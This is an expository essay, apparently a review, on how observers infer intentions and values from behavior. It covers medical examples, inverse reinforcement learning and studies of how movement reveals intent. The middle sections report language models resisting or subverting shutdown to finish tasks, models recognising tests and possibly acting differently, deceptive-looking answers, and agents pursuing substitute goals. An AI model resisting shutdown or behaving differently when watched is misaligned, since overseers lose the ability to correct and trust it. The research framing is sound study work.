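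If a model leaves out a variable, the definition can also fail to count something a person plainly wants as intended. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies for an exam, which lowers the student's utility by 1. Good grades add 10 and lead to a job that adds another 10. If the job alone were guaranteed, the student would still study, because the total would be 19 with studying and 10 without. If the grades were guaranteed, the student wouldn't study, because the job would follow anyway and the total would be 20. Since guaranteeing the grades is enough by itself, minimality excludes the job, and the student apparently doesn't intend to get it. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring solves the problem. The accomplishment and the job are then separate ends, and the student intends both.

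Adding variables doesn't help when two descriptions must be true or false together. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, describe a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. They argue that he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance but does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance, although he knows that the two are equivalent. Guaranteeing one would guarantee the other, so no test based on guarantees can distinguish them.

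Khaitovich and Özgün instead develop a logic in which people can intend only what bears on the decision they face. Because equivalent statements can have different topics, one may bear on the decision when the other does not. In their view, the patient can control whether his chances improve but not whether some risk remains. This fits Davidson's idea that an act is intentional under some descriptions and not others. To use their logic, an observer would have to know how the patient understood the choice as well as what he valued and believed.

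### Changes in behavior instead of known values

Ward and colleagues also give a definition for observers who don't know an agent's values. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If the agent does, it *behaviorally intends* that outcome, again subject to minimality. For example, an economist who sees a doctor stop injecting once relief is guaranteed can conclude that the doctor intended relief, without knowing how much the doctor valued it.

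They prove that this version agrees with the original one under two assumptions:

1. The agent chooses a policy with the highest expected value after every possible change to the situation.
2. The agent follows its original policy instead of an alternative only if the original is strictly better.

The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing relief doesn't change the value of injecting, which would have brought relief anyway. Suppose doctor 1 stops injecting when relief is guaranteed. Under the first assumption, doing nothing must now be at least as good as injecting, so doctor 1 intended relief by the original definition. Conversely, if the guarantee makes doing nothing better than injecting, an optimal doctor must stop. If it makes the two equally good, the second assumption implies that the doctor stops.

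The observer and the agent must also have the same causal model. Grace, who thinks the powder is sugar, would stop stirring it into her friend's coffee if someone told her that the friend was certain to die of the poison in the jar. She would stop because she had learned what the powder was, so her stopping would not be evidence that she had been trying to kill anyone.

Compagno objects to the 2018 definition because it assumes that people maximize expected utility, whereas Anscombe wanted to understand why they do what they actually do. The equivalence theorem has the same limitation. The doctors in the injection example are noisy, so they don't always choose the best option. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, guaranteeing the effects would change their chances of injecting as follows:

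| | No guarantee | Relief guaranteed | Death guaranteed | Both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 88% | 12% | 95% | 27% |
| Doctor 2 | 88% | 88% | 27% | 27% |
| Doctor 4 | More than 99% | 88% | 95% | 27% |
| Either colleague | 88% | 62% | 62% | 27% |

Doctor 1 injects more often when the death is guaranteed, because holding back no longer prevents it. This is a change of policy, so a literal reading of the behavioral definition implies that doctor 1 intends the death. An observer could avoid this conclusion by asking whether the guarantee makes doing nothing at least as likely as injecting. With two options, this rule gives the same answers as the original definition. It also gives the same answer for both colleagues.

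*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward's definition but applies it to the design of an algorithm. An outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This test may reveal what the designers wanted, but an algorithm can turn out to pursue something else.

The economist cannot fill in the last three columns of the table from the ward's records, because neither effect has ever been certain without an injection. For an automated agent, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes filling such gaps by generating scenarios similar to the recorded one and measuring the evidence for intention in each. If the combined evidence is inconclusive, the method generates more scenarios, up to a limit set in advance.

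## Changing the situation to test an intention

A test that guarantees an effect is easy to define but hard to run. Nobody can promise a doctor that a patient's pain will stop whether or not the doctor treats it. But an observer can sometimes change the doctor's options, or wait for something like a new drug to change them.

### A second drug

Suppose the new drug relieves pain as well as the old one, has the same cost of 1 and does not shorten life. The doctor must give the patient one drug or the other.

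| | Value of the old drug | Value of the new drug | Chance of choosing the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 (relief 4, death −1) | 2 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Doctor 2 (relief 0, death 3) | 2 | −1 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent doctor (relief 3, death 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

Doctors 1 and 2 would give the same answers if they compared written cases honestly. But doctor 2 could lie about a written case without losing anything, whereas choosing the new drug for show means giving up the death that doctor 2 wants.

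If the health economist thinks doctors 1 and 2 are equally likely and sees a doctor choose the new drug, the probability that this is doctor 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.05), or 0.94. If the doctor chooses the old drug, the probability falls to 0.22. An economist who started with odds of nine to one for doctor 1 would still favor doctor 1 by about 2.5 to 1 after one choice of the old drug, but would favor doctor 2 after two. Injections in the old ward would not have changed the odds, however many the economist saw.

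Choosing the old drug does not show that a doctor wants the patient to die, because the indifferent doctor, who aims only at relief, also chooses it half the time. The economist would need to see repeated choices to tell indifference from a wish for the patient to die.

Some changes alter what the doctors do without helping to identify why they do it. If the old drug took no effort to give, its effort penalty would fall from 1 to 0, and injecting would be worth 3 to doctor 1 and doctor 2. Each would then inject 95% of the time instead of 88%.

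A short calculation shows which changes help. Doctor 1 gives relief 4 more than doctor 2 does and gives death 4 less. When they choose between the same two options, their leads for the first option therefore differ by

4 × (extra relief from the first option − extra death from the first option).

Comparing the old drug with doing nothing gives 4 × (1 − 1) = 0. A half dose also gives 0, and the cost does not appear in the calculation. Comparing the new drug with the old one gives 4 × (0 − (−1)) = 4. A probe can distinguish these doctors only if it separates effects that previously occurred together.

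*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a general version of this rule. If some combination of features has the same total under every option, an observer may never learn how much the person values that combination, whatever rewards or penalties the observer adds to the task. In the old ward, relief minus death is 0 whether the doctor injects or not. If a hospital paid or fined doctors for each injection, it would learn only how strongly they favor injecting overall.

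### Choosing the next experiment

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why an observer may be unable to identify a reward function. In representational unidentifiability, some reward functions express the same preferences in different units, and no experiment could or should separate them. In experimental unidentifiability, the observer has not yet tried an environment in which the candidates lead to different behavior.

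In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through y when this takes no extra steps. A second maze shows that it does value y. A third shows that it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

An observer who could redesign the environment at will would need few experiments to infer an agent's reward. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always chooses what is best for it and that its reward depends only on the state it reaches. The observer first finds the best state by having the agent choose between pairs of states in a knockout tournament, then finds the worst state in the same way. The observer then lets the agent choose between having each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent prefers a 50–50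 gamble to a state, that state is worth less than the midpoint. The observer adjusts the odds for each state and repeats the test, and each round halves the uncertainty about every state at once. With 100 states, about 21 experiments would determine all the values to within a hundredth of the range. Ramsey's method of bets is similar, but here the observer learns from what the agent does.

Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. Their algorithm looks for the maze that would rule out the most reward functions even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. In simulations, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the algorithm's largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at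 random. With only one maze, the lowest error was above 5.

Amin, Jiang and Singh vary the rewards instead. Suppose a person can stay in a state or leave for one worth 0, and the observer can add a bonus or a fine for staying. Someone who stays when the fine is 2 but leaves when it is 4 must value the state between 2 and 4, so the observer tries 3 next. Because the observer can test every state at once, the number of tasks needed depends only on how precise the estimates must be.

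Amin and colleagues also consider an observer who has no control over the tasks. The observer proposes what to do in each one, and the person gives a demonstration whenever the proposal is clearly worse than what they would have done. The paper proves that a good algorithm will make only a limited number of these mistakes, but it may never find the person's reward function. If the same task keeps returning, the observer can copy the first demonstration forever without learning the reason for it. Similarly, an economist who only wants to predict prescriptions in the old ward doesn't need to know the reasons for them until the new drug arrives.

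### Separating altruism from self-interest

An observer can sometimes change the people around an agent more easily than the agent's options. Suppose Ann and Ben work in a kitchen, and Ann often stays late to finish the cooking. She may like cooking, or she may want to help Ben, who gets a reward of 4 when the cooking is done. Ann's altruism is the weight she puts on a colleague's reward, and it is negative if she wants the colleague to do badly.

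| | Ann's own value for finishing | Altruism | Total with Ben (4) | Total with Carol (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind Ann | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Selfish Ann | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Spiteful Ann | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | 4 |

If going home is worth 0, each version of Ann stays 88% of the time when she works with Ben. When she works with Carol, who doesn't care whether the cooking gets done, kind Ann stays 50% of the time, selfish Ann 88% and spiteful Ann 98%.

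Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a general result of this kind for games in which nobody's rewards or altruism are known beforehand. Their pool has one more agent than the game needs, and the observer sees each agent in two different groups. The data then determine everyone's altruism exactly, and everyone's own rewards up to an added constant, if and only if changing the group changes the course of the game enough for each agent, so replacing Ben with someone just like him would not help.

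The theorem assumes that the agents know each other's rewards and respond to each other's behavior in equilibrium. It also assumes that each agent is equally altruistic toward everyone, which is often false. If Ann dislikes Carol, she may go home when they work together even though she is kind to most people.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on simulated agents, using a scale on which random guessing has an error of 1. In three-player games with a pool of four agents, their best method had an error of 0.024 for altruism when the data came from several groups, and 0.352 when the same amount of data came from one group. Another method had an error of only 0.059 with one group, perhaps because its starting assumptions about likely rewards made up for some of the missing information.

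They then simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The aim was to infer what each chef wanted and build a partner that could be as helpful as required. An existing method used only one pair of chefs. Making its partner more altruistic did not help the colleague and sometimes harmed it, because the partner was acting on a wrong inference about what the colleague wanted.

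**Varying the payoffs.** Ann might also help Ben because she dislikes being better off than he is. Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person divides a fixed sum with another. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point out that this game cannot separate altruism from a dislike of inequality. If someone who has more gives away a dollar, the other person gains a dollar and the gap shrinks by two. If the giver's feelings are proportional to these amounts, a weight of 0.4 on the other person's gain has the same effect as a weight of 0.2 on shrinking the gap.

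Stanley and colleagues had people choose between two pairs of payoffs. Each payoff was drawn at random from 1 to 5, giving 625 possible games. Some of these games distinguish between motives. If the chooser gets 2 regardless and the other person gets 3 or 5, an altruist prefers 5 and someone who only dislikes inequality prefers 3. Participants also predicted other people's choices. A model that treated motives as matters of degree and updated its estimates by Bayes' rule after each choice matched these predictions better than over 15,000 models that sorted people into types.

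Most people put positive weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, but expected others to dislike being behind more.

The separation still depends partly on the formula. Stanley and colleagues give an example with weights for one's own payoff, the other player's payoff, dislike of being ahead and dislike of being behind. If these feelings were strictly proportional to the amounts, even the full set of 625 games would leave one ambiguity. An analyst could add 0.1 to the weights on one's own payoff and on dislike of being ahead, subtract 0.1 from the other two weights, and predict the same choices. The formula avoids this by letting feelings grow faster or slower than the amounts.

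### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Engineers know what reward they used to train a system but may not know what it has learned to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right end required the same behavior.

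Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In this experiment, moving the coin had the same role as the second drug.

The result did not show exactly what the agent was pursuing, since the end of the level also had a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached it, it kept going right and passed through. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Someone who looked only at those estimates would have inferred a different goal from someone who watched the behavior.

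Another of their experiments tested whether an agent had come to treat a means as an end. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The coffee drinker from earlier would not go out of their way to collect beans they could not use.

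In a third case, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. There may have been no single right answer, because nothing in its training had determined whether color or shape mattered.

Langosco and colleagues also asked how to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a fixed routine. On a small grid, they compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading to some square with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary routine. From this comparison, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was pursuing a goal when it kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

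Including these probes in training can change what an agent learns. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and finds that varying the coin's position over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines which levels can expose an agent that pursues a substitute goal instead of the intended one. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way to pursue the substitute goal is also a best way to pursue the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one of the best ways to pursue the substitute goal scores poorly on the intended one. If distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, an agent that always pursues the substitute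 goal can still score close to the maximum.

To remedy this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have an adversary choose the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary will tend to choose levels where ignoring it lowers the score. They prove that this works if the optimization is nearly perfect, and in their experiments it reduced the problem but did not always eliminate it. The adversary's search resembles Amin and Singh's search for informative mazes, but it requires a correct score for the intended goal in every level it chooses.

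### Shutdown and unfinished tasks

The same question arises when a language model interferes with an attempt to turn it off. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. The rate depended on how clear and strong the instruction was. To the researchers' surprise, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages.

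A model might resist shutdown because it values staying on, because it wants to finish the task, or because it thinks the user wants it to finish. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations by changing the situation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of math problems and interrupted it with a shutdown notice. They counted the model as compliant only if its very next step was to allow the shutdown.

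| Situation | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

Each row describes about 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, in 500 runs each.

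The last two rows most directly test whether the model values staying on for its own sake. If it did, it would still have a reason to resist after finishing its work, and more reason when it faced replacement. The results count strongly against an overriding drive to survive, but they do not exclude a weak one. If the model's true rate of resistance were 0.3%, about one in twenty sets of 1,000 runs would still show no resistance. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, that rate means a lead of about 5.8 for complying. A model that valued obedience at 9 and its own survival at 1 would have a lead of 8 and would show no resistance in about seven out of ten sets of 1,000 runs.

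The original team had not claimed that the models had a survival drive, and it agrees that a drive to complete the task explains much of the behavior. But in its own tests, at least one model still resisted after the same kind of clarification. A member of the team adds that a determined researcher can find instructions that remove almost any particular behavior, so finding such instructions does not explain why the behavior occurred.

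Researchers disagree partly about whether it matters that a model resists shutdown only as a means to another goal. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. By their definition, the robot intends to stay on as a means to getting the coffee. A model that resists to finish its math problems would likewise intend to keep running, even if it placed no value on survival itself. Some researchers see this as the original worry about advanced AI, since almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being turned off. Others find the results reassuring because the behavior depended on a goal that people had supplied and could override with a clear instruction. The first group replies that an instruction about shutdown would not stop the model from pursuing the same goal in other unwanted ways.

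### When a probe changes the agent

A changed situation reliably tests an agent's intention only if the agent keeps the same values and understands what has changed. Otherwise, its behavior could be misleading whether or not it changes. The CoinRun agent, for instance, may have failed to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. If so, its behavior would reflect what it could recognize as much as what it was pursuing.

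Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a similar problem in testing whether language models deceive people on purpose. In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One test is for the owner to act obviously skeptical. If the dog keeps whining, habit becomes the more likely explanation.

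Smith and colleagues recommend closely related scenarios of this kind for language models too, but note that a model's beliefs are much less stable than an animal's. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, then infer its beliefs from what it does. But the observer often knows neither what a language model wants nor what it believes, and a new prompt may change both.

Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was a different model called Qwen. It was then very hard to make Gemini say otherwise, and they think the prompt had really changed its belief. When another prompt cast Gemini as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, it answered in the style of a story, describing its posture and steady voice. It nearly always dropped the role when asked. The same false statement could therefore come from a mistaken belief, an attempt to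 deceive, or a willingness to play along with a story.

Instructions can also produce behavior that merely looks like deception. In one test, a user asks a model a multiple-choice question, says that the right answer would help them do serious harm, and demands a single-letter reply. One model, Gemma, often gave a wrong letter, which seems like an attempt to mislead the user, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying both to refuse and to follow the format.

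A probe may also fail if the agent knows it is being tested. Suppose a hospital committee watches doctors 1 and 2 choose between the drugs, and being seen to choose the old one lowers a doctor's reward by 5. The old drug is then worth −3 to both of them. Doctor 1 chooses the new drug more than 99% of the time, but doctor 2 now chooses it 88% of the time. A choice of the new drug would raise the probability that the doctor is doctor 1 from 0.5 to only 0.53, compared with 0.94 when nobody is watching.

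Language models can often recognize a test. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would be likely to meet various prompts in real use. Most judged prompts from a popular honesty test much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a test prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher". In the Google DeepMind shutdown experiment, the model sometimes considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. A model that reasons this way might comply in a test and resist elsewhere, or resist in a test because it thinks resisting is the solution.

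### Rivals that remain

Even with a probe that changes nothing else, an observer can compare only the explanations they have thought of. The economist calculated the figure of 0.94 by assuming that the doctor was either doctor 1 or doctor 2. Suppose the new drug's manufacturer secretly pays doctor 2 an amount worth 4 for each use. The new drug is then worth −1 + 4 = 3 to doctor 2, the same as to doctor 1, and both choose it 73% of the time. The economist could discover this by removing the payment, but would first have to suspect that it existed.

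Each new feature an observer takes seriously may require another probe to separate it from the others. An act has endlessly many true descriptions, so no finite series of probes can test a separate value for each. In practice, observers stop when the remaining alternatives seem far-fetched or would make no difference to their purpose. Smith and colleagues give an example of a difference that may not matter, in which someone arrives at work without a keycard and says they left it at home. The person might believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom or on some flat surface. Several such beliefs may predict the same behavior in every situation of interest, and there may be no fact about exactly which one the person has.

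The two colleagues who value relief and an earlier death at 1.5 each are a different kind of case, because the economist already knows that the difference in their intentions matters. Offering them the new drug would not show whether a colleague had been injecting to relieve pain or to hasten death. Each values the new drug at 0.5 and the old drug at 2, so the softmax rule predicts that either colleague will switch 18% of the time.

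## What context, fine movement and longer observation reveal

An observer who cannot change the situation can still look at it more closely. The health economist records only "inject" or "do nothing." A camera in the ward would also show how the doctor picked up the syringe, which other drugs were on the tray and what the doctor did over the next hour. Any of these details might distinguish two doctors whose original records are the same.

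### The surgeon and the scalpel

One well-known case suggests that watching a movement won't reveal the intention behind it. *The motor theory of social cognition* (Jacob and Jeannerod, 2005) presents the case, and *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?* (Jacob, 2008) retells it. Dr. Jekyll is a renowned surgeon who removes the appendixes of anesthetized patients to cure them. Mr. Hyde is a sadist who makes exactly the same hand movements on victims who are paralyzed but not anesthetized, because he enjoys their pain. Jekyll and Hyde are the same man, so observers can't tell them apart by strength or training.

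The argument was against a theory about mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it watches another animal do so. Some researchers proposed that people discover each other's intentions by mentally copying the movements they see. Jacob and Jeannerod replied that this is neither sufficient nor necessary for reading another mind. Jacob distinguishes a motor intention, which guides the hand, from the prior intention that the movement serves. A person who presses a light switch may have the same motor intention whether they want the light on or off, so an observer who mentally copied the press would learn only the motor intention. Copying isn't necessary either, because people readily see moving triangles and circles as chasing or comforting one another, although these shapes have no bodies to copy.

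Jekyll and Hyde move identically by stipulation. Whether a real person would move the same way under both aims is an empirical question. Even if the movements matched, an observer who saw the preparations would know that only one patient had received an anesthetic.

### What a grasp gives away

Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the Brain*, argue that an intention affects how a person plans a movement, so someone who watched Hyde reach for the scalpel could tell him from Jekyll without seeing the rest of the room. In one experiment they cite, people took hold of a bottle to pour from it, move it, throw it or pass it to someone, and those about to pour extended their middle and ring fingers further. In another, people gripped a bottle higher up when they were going to pour from it than when they were only going to lift it.

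*Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (Cavallo, Koul and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed test. The researchers asked 17 people to grasp a bottle, either to pour water into a glass or to drink. They recorded 512 grasps and measured 16 features, such as the height of the wrist, at ten points in each. A statistical classifier that used only the reach and the grasp sorted 92.3% of the movements correctly.

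Human observers did much worse. They watched videos that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, then said whether the person was going to pour or drink. Cavallo and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.608 for the 100 grasps most typical of their kind. Other observers, who saw a fuller range of 256 grasps, averaged 0.531, which was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers then modeled which features had influenced people's answers and used the model to pick 100 new grasps that ought to be easy to read. Observers got 67.7% of these right. In a later experiment, reported in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, observers identified 74% of drinking grasps and 73% of pouring grasps.

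Results from more natural scenes are less encouraging. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, filmed four actors from across a table as they reached for a cup to drink from it or to move it, wearing hats that hid their eyes. In a first experiment with 30 people, the typical observer was right 50.8% of the time. In a larger, preregistered experiment, the average was 46.9%, and the data strongly supported the conclusion that people did no better than guessing. Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the movements, so it is unclear whether the actors gave no clues or the observers failed to use them.

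Some observers detect a difference in movement but misread it. In *Reading out bodily cues to predict interactions*, 27 of 40 people could distinguish someone who was about to pass an object from someone who was about to put it down, but 7 of the 27 consistently named the wrong intention. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* explains that most experiments ask people to choose between intentions the experimenter has already listed, which makes the task easier than it is in ordinary life.

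Movements can therefore carry traces of an intention, though people are poor at reading them. Two acts with different intentions may look identical in one record but differ in a more detailed one. For example, the hospital's database may record two injections as "inject" even though they look different on film. Anyone who doubts that behavior can reveal the doctors' intentions has to specify how much of the behavior the observer sees.

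The bottle experiments still don't answer the surgeon challenge. Pouring and drinking require different movements after the grasp, so people have a practical reason to hold the bottle differently. Jekyll and Hyde both go on to make the same incision, and doctors 1 and 2 both go on to press the plunger. Because the next movement is the same, their earlier movements may not differ as the grasps did, even if the aims within each pair are very different. The studies that come closest compare social intentions. Ansuini and colleagues report that observers could distinguish people who reached for an object to cooperate from those who reached to compete, even when only the arm was visible. But cooperation and competition also place different demands on speed and timing. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, a classifier was right 47.6% of the time about which of three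 actions an opponent intended, compared with 33.3% for guessing, but it too was predicting the next action.

Training a classifier on injections would also be difficult in practice. Cavallo and colleagues could train theirs because they had told each person whether to pour or drink. The economist would need films of doctors whose intentions were already known, and volunteers asked to pretend to kill a patient might not move like someone who meant to do it.

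### What else the person could have done

People rely heavily on the setting when they interpret a movement. Jacob describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people saw a hand grasp a mug, either on a table set for tea or on one where tea was over. Viewers could report an intention to clean up in the second scene as easily as an intention to drink in the first. The experimenters thought that activity in areas with mirror neurons represented the intention. Jacob objects that the viewers could have inferred the intention from the table first, and that this inference could have caused the activity.

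The setting also shows what a person had to do to reach a goal. Levine and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a figure jump over a wall to reach an object. The experimenters then removed the wall, so jumping was no longer an efficient way to reach the object. Infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the figure made the same jump than when it went straight to the object.

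*Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) applied the same idea to imitation. Infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead, either while her hands were busy holding a blanket around her or while they were free. Infants copied the head touch more often when her hands had been free. The researchers argued that an adult with busy hands had to use her head, while one with free hands must have had some reason for preferring it. A simpler explanation may be that infants can more easily copy the position of an adult who leans forward with her hands on the table than that of an adult wrapped in a blanket.

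In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) held an offer fixed and varied the alternatives. One person proposed how to divide 10 points, and the other could accept or reject the proposal. If the second person rejected it, neither got anything. The fixed offer gave 8 points to the proposer and 2 to the other person. People rejected it most often when the proposer could have offered an equal split, and least often when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything.

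A softmax calculation shows why the alternatives should matter. Suppose a selfish proposer values only their own points, at 1 each. A fair-minded proposer also values their own points at 1 each but loses 1 for each point of difference between the two shares. An observer initially considers the two kinds equally likely, then sees the 8–2 offer.

| What else the proposer could have offered (proposer's share first) | Chance that a selfish proposer offers 8–2 | Chance that a fair-minded proposer offers 8–2 | Probability that the proposer is selfish |
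|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2–8 | More than 0.99 | More than 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Nothing else | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10–0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The same offer is strong evidence of selfishness in the first row and reasonably strong evidence of fairness in the last. In the middle rows it is evidence of neither, because both selfish and fair proposers would have made it.

A rejection is a less direct measure than the last column, because someone who hates having the smaller share may turn down 2 points even if the proposer had no choice. The differences between conditions suggest that people were also judging the proposer. They show how people interpret an offer, but not whether that interpretation is right.

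The economist should record which drugs were available. If some wards already stock the safer new drug and others don't, an injection of the old one means different things in different wards. Comparing the wards would give the economist much the same evidence as a deliberate probe, as long as doctors with different values hadn't chosen their wards based on which drugs they stocked.

### When the prior decides

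Observers combine what they see with what they expected beforehand, and Bayes' rule is the formula for doing this. *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains* (Qian, Kryven and colleagues, 2021) applies the rule to people reaching for one of 18 objects on a table. Its model starts by treating all 18 as equally likely and updates the probabilities as the arm moves. When the actor stood at the table with nothing in the way, viewers could identify the object almost perfectly after seeing 80% of a video in which the actor's face was blurred. Reaches toward different objects soon look different, so the starting probabilities matter less and less. But knowing which object a person is reaching for doesn't reveal what they want it for.

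For the two aims in the injection example, the rule is

P(relief | act) ÷ P(death | act) = [P(act | relief) ÷ P(act | death)] × [P(relief) ÷ P(death)].

If the act is equally likely under both intentions, the first ratio on the right is 1, and observing the act leaves the prior odds unchanged. This is why the researcher's odds stayed at nine to one regardless of the number of injections in the old ward.

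Levine and colleagues tested what prior people use. They gave adults the story of Hank and the ordinary side track, with a train in place of the trolley, and asked why he threw the switch. With no information about his intention, 59 of 60 chose "to save the five" over "to kill the one." Participants could have inferred this from the numbers, since someone who liked killing would have let the train hit the five. The researchers therefore reversed the tracks in a second experiment, so that Hank saved one person and killed five, and 54 of 57 still said he had acted to save the one.

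Only 30% of people thought throwing the switch was permissible when it killed five, compared with 72% when it saved five, so people could presume a good intention and still condemn the act.

Some people kept the presumption even when the story contradicted it. When the first story said that Hank wanted to kill the man on the side track, 18 of 55 people still answered that he had acted to save the five. The question allowed only two answers, though, so some people may have had doubts they couldn't express. The earlier trolley study avoided this problem by asking about each aim separately.

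In a third experiment, preschool children heard about a girl who put up a gate that kept a hungry squirrel away from five children's cookies but sent it to eat another child's. Of the children who heard nothing about her intention, 33 of 50 said she had not made that child sad on purpose, compared with 5 of 36 who heard that she meant to. The presumption was weaker in children than in adults, but the children who heard nothing about her intention answered much like those who heard that she meant well, 28 of 47 of whom said she had not done it on purpose.

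If nine in ten doctors inject to relieve pain, an observer who always assumes that motive will be right 90% of the time but wrong about every doctor who injects to kill. A prior can therefore make an observer accurate on average without helping an ethics committee determine whether the one doctor it is investigating is an exception.

Even imperfect evidence from movement could change this. If a classifier identified the aim of 92.3% of injections correctly, as Cavallo and colleagues' did for grasps, and was equally accurate for both aims, it would be 12 times as likely to answer "death" for a doctor who aimed at death as for one who aimed at relief. That answer would turn odds of nine to one for relief into odds of four to three for death. For an observer who was right 74% of the time, the same answer would be only about 2.8 times as likely, and the odds would still favor relief by about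 3.2 to one.

A prior can also come from what an observer has already seen a person do. Levine and colleagues describe a study of ten-month-old infants who watched someone pull a cloth with a toy on it. Infants of this age can interpret the pull as an attempt to get either the cloth or the toy. If they had earlier seen the same person reach for the toy by itself, they tended to interpret the pull as an attempt to get the toy.

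### Watching for longer

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured how much a long record of behavior reveals when the observer's inferences can be checked. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play a text adventure under 36 character profiles. Each profile combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine moral outlooks from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which range from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil." The character crossed a grid of 100 rooms, deciding how to handle treasure and moral dilemmas. They then trained classifiers to identify the profile from the record of play, using 10,338 games that averaged 116 steps.

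The classifiers identified the motivation 98–100% of the time. Their best accuracy for moral outlook was 34.0%, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 23.2% for "lawful neutral" characters to 59.4% for "chaotic evil" ones. Starace and Soule attribute the gap to how many outlooks can lead to the same act. A character might help a stranger out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep a balance between good and evil. Betrayal and exploitation fit fewer outlooks, so they are easier to attribute.

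The game's design helped to tell the characters' motivations apart. One treasure was a heavy golden idol, which a character seeking wealth should take and one in a hurry should leave. The idol served as a built-in test of motivation, much as the second drug tells the doctors apart. The dilemmas distinguished the characters' outlooks less well. When the designers raised the share of rooms with tests of values from 30% to 81%, the accuracy of one type of classifier rose only from 19.2% to 23.0%.

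Several features of the design limit what follows from these figures:

- Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character's choices scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with its profile. Characters that drift or hide their aims would probably be harder to identify.
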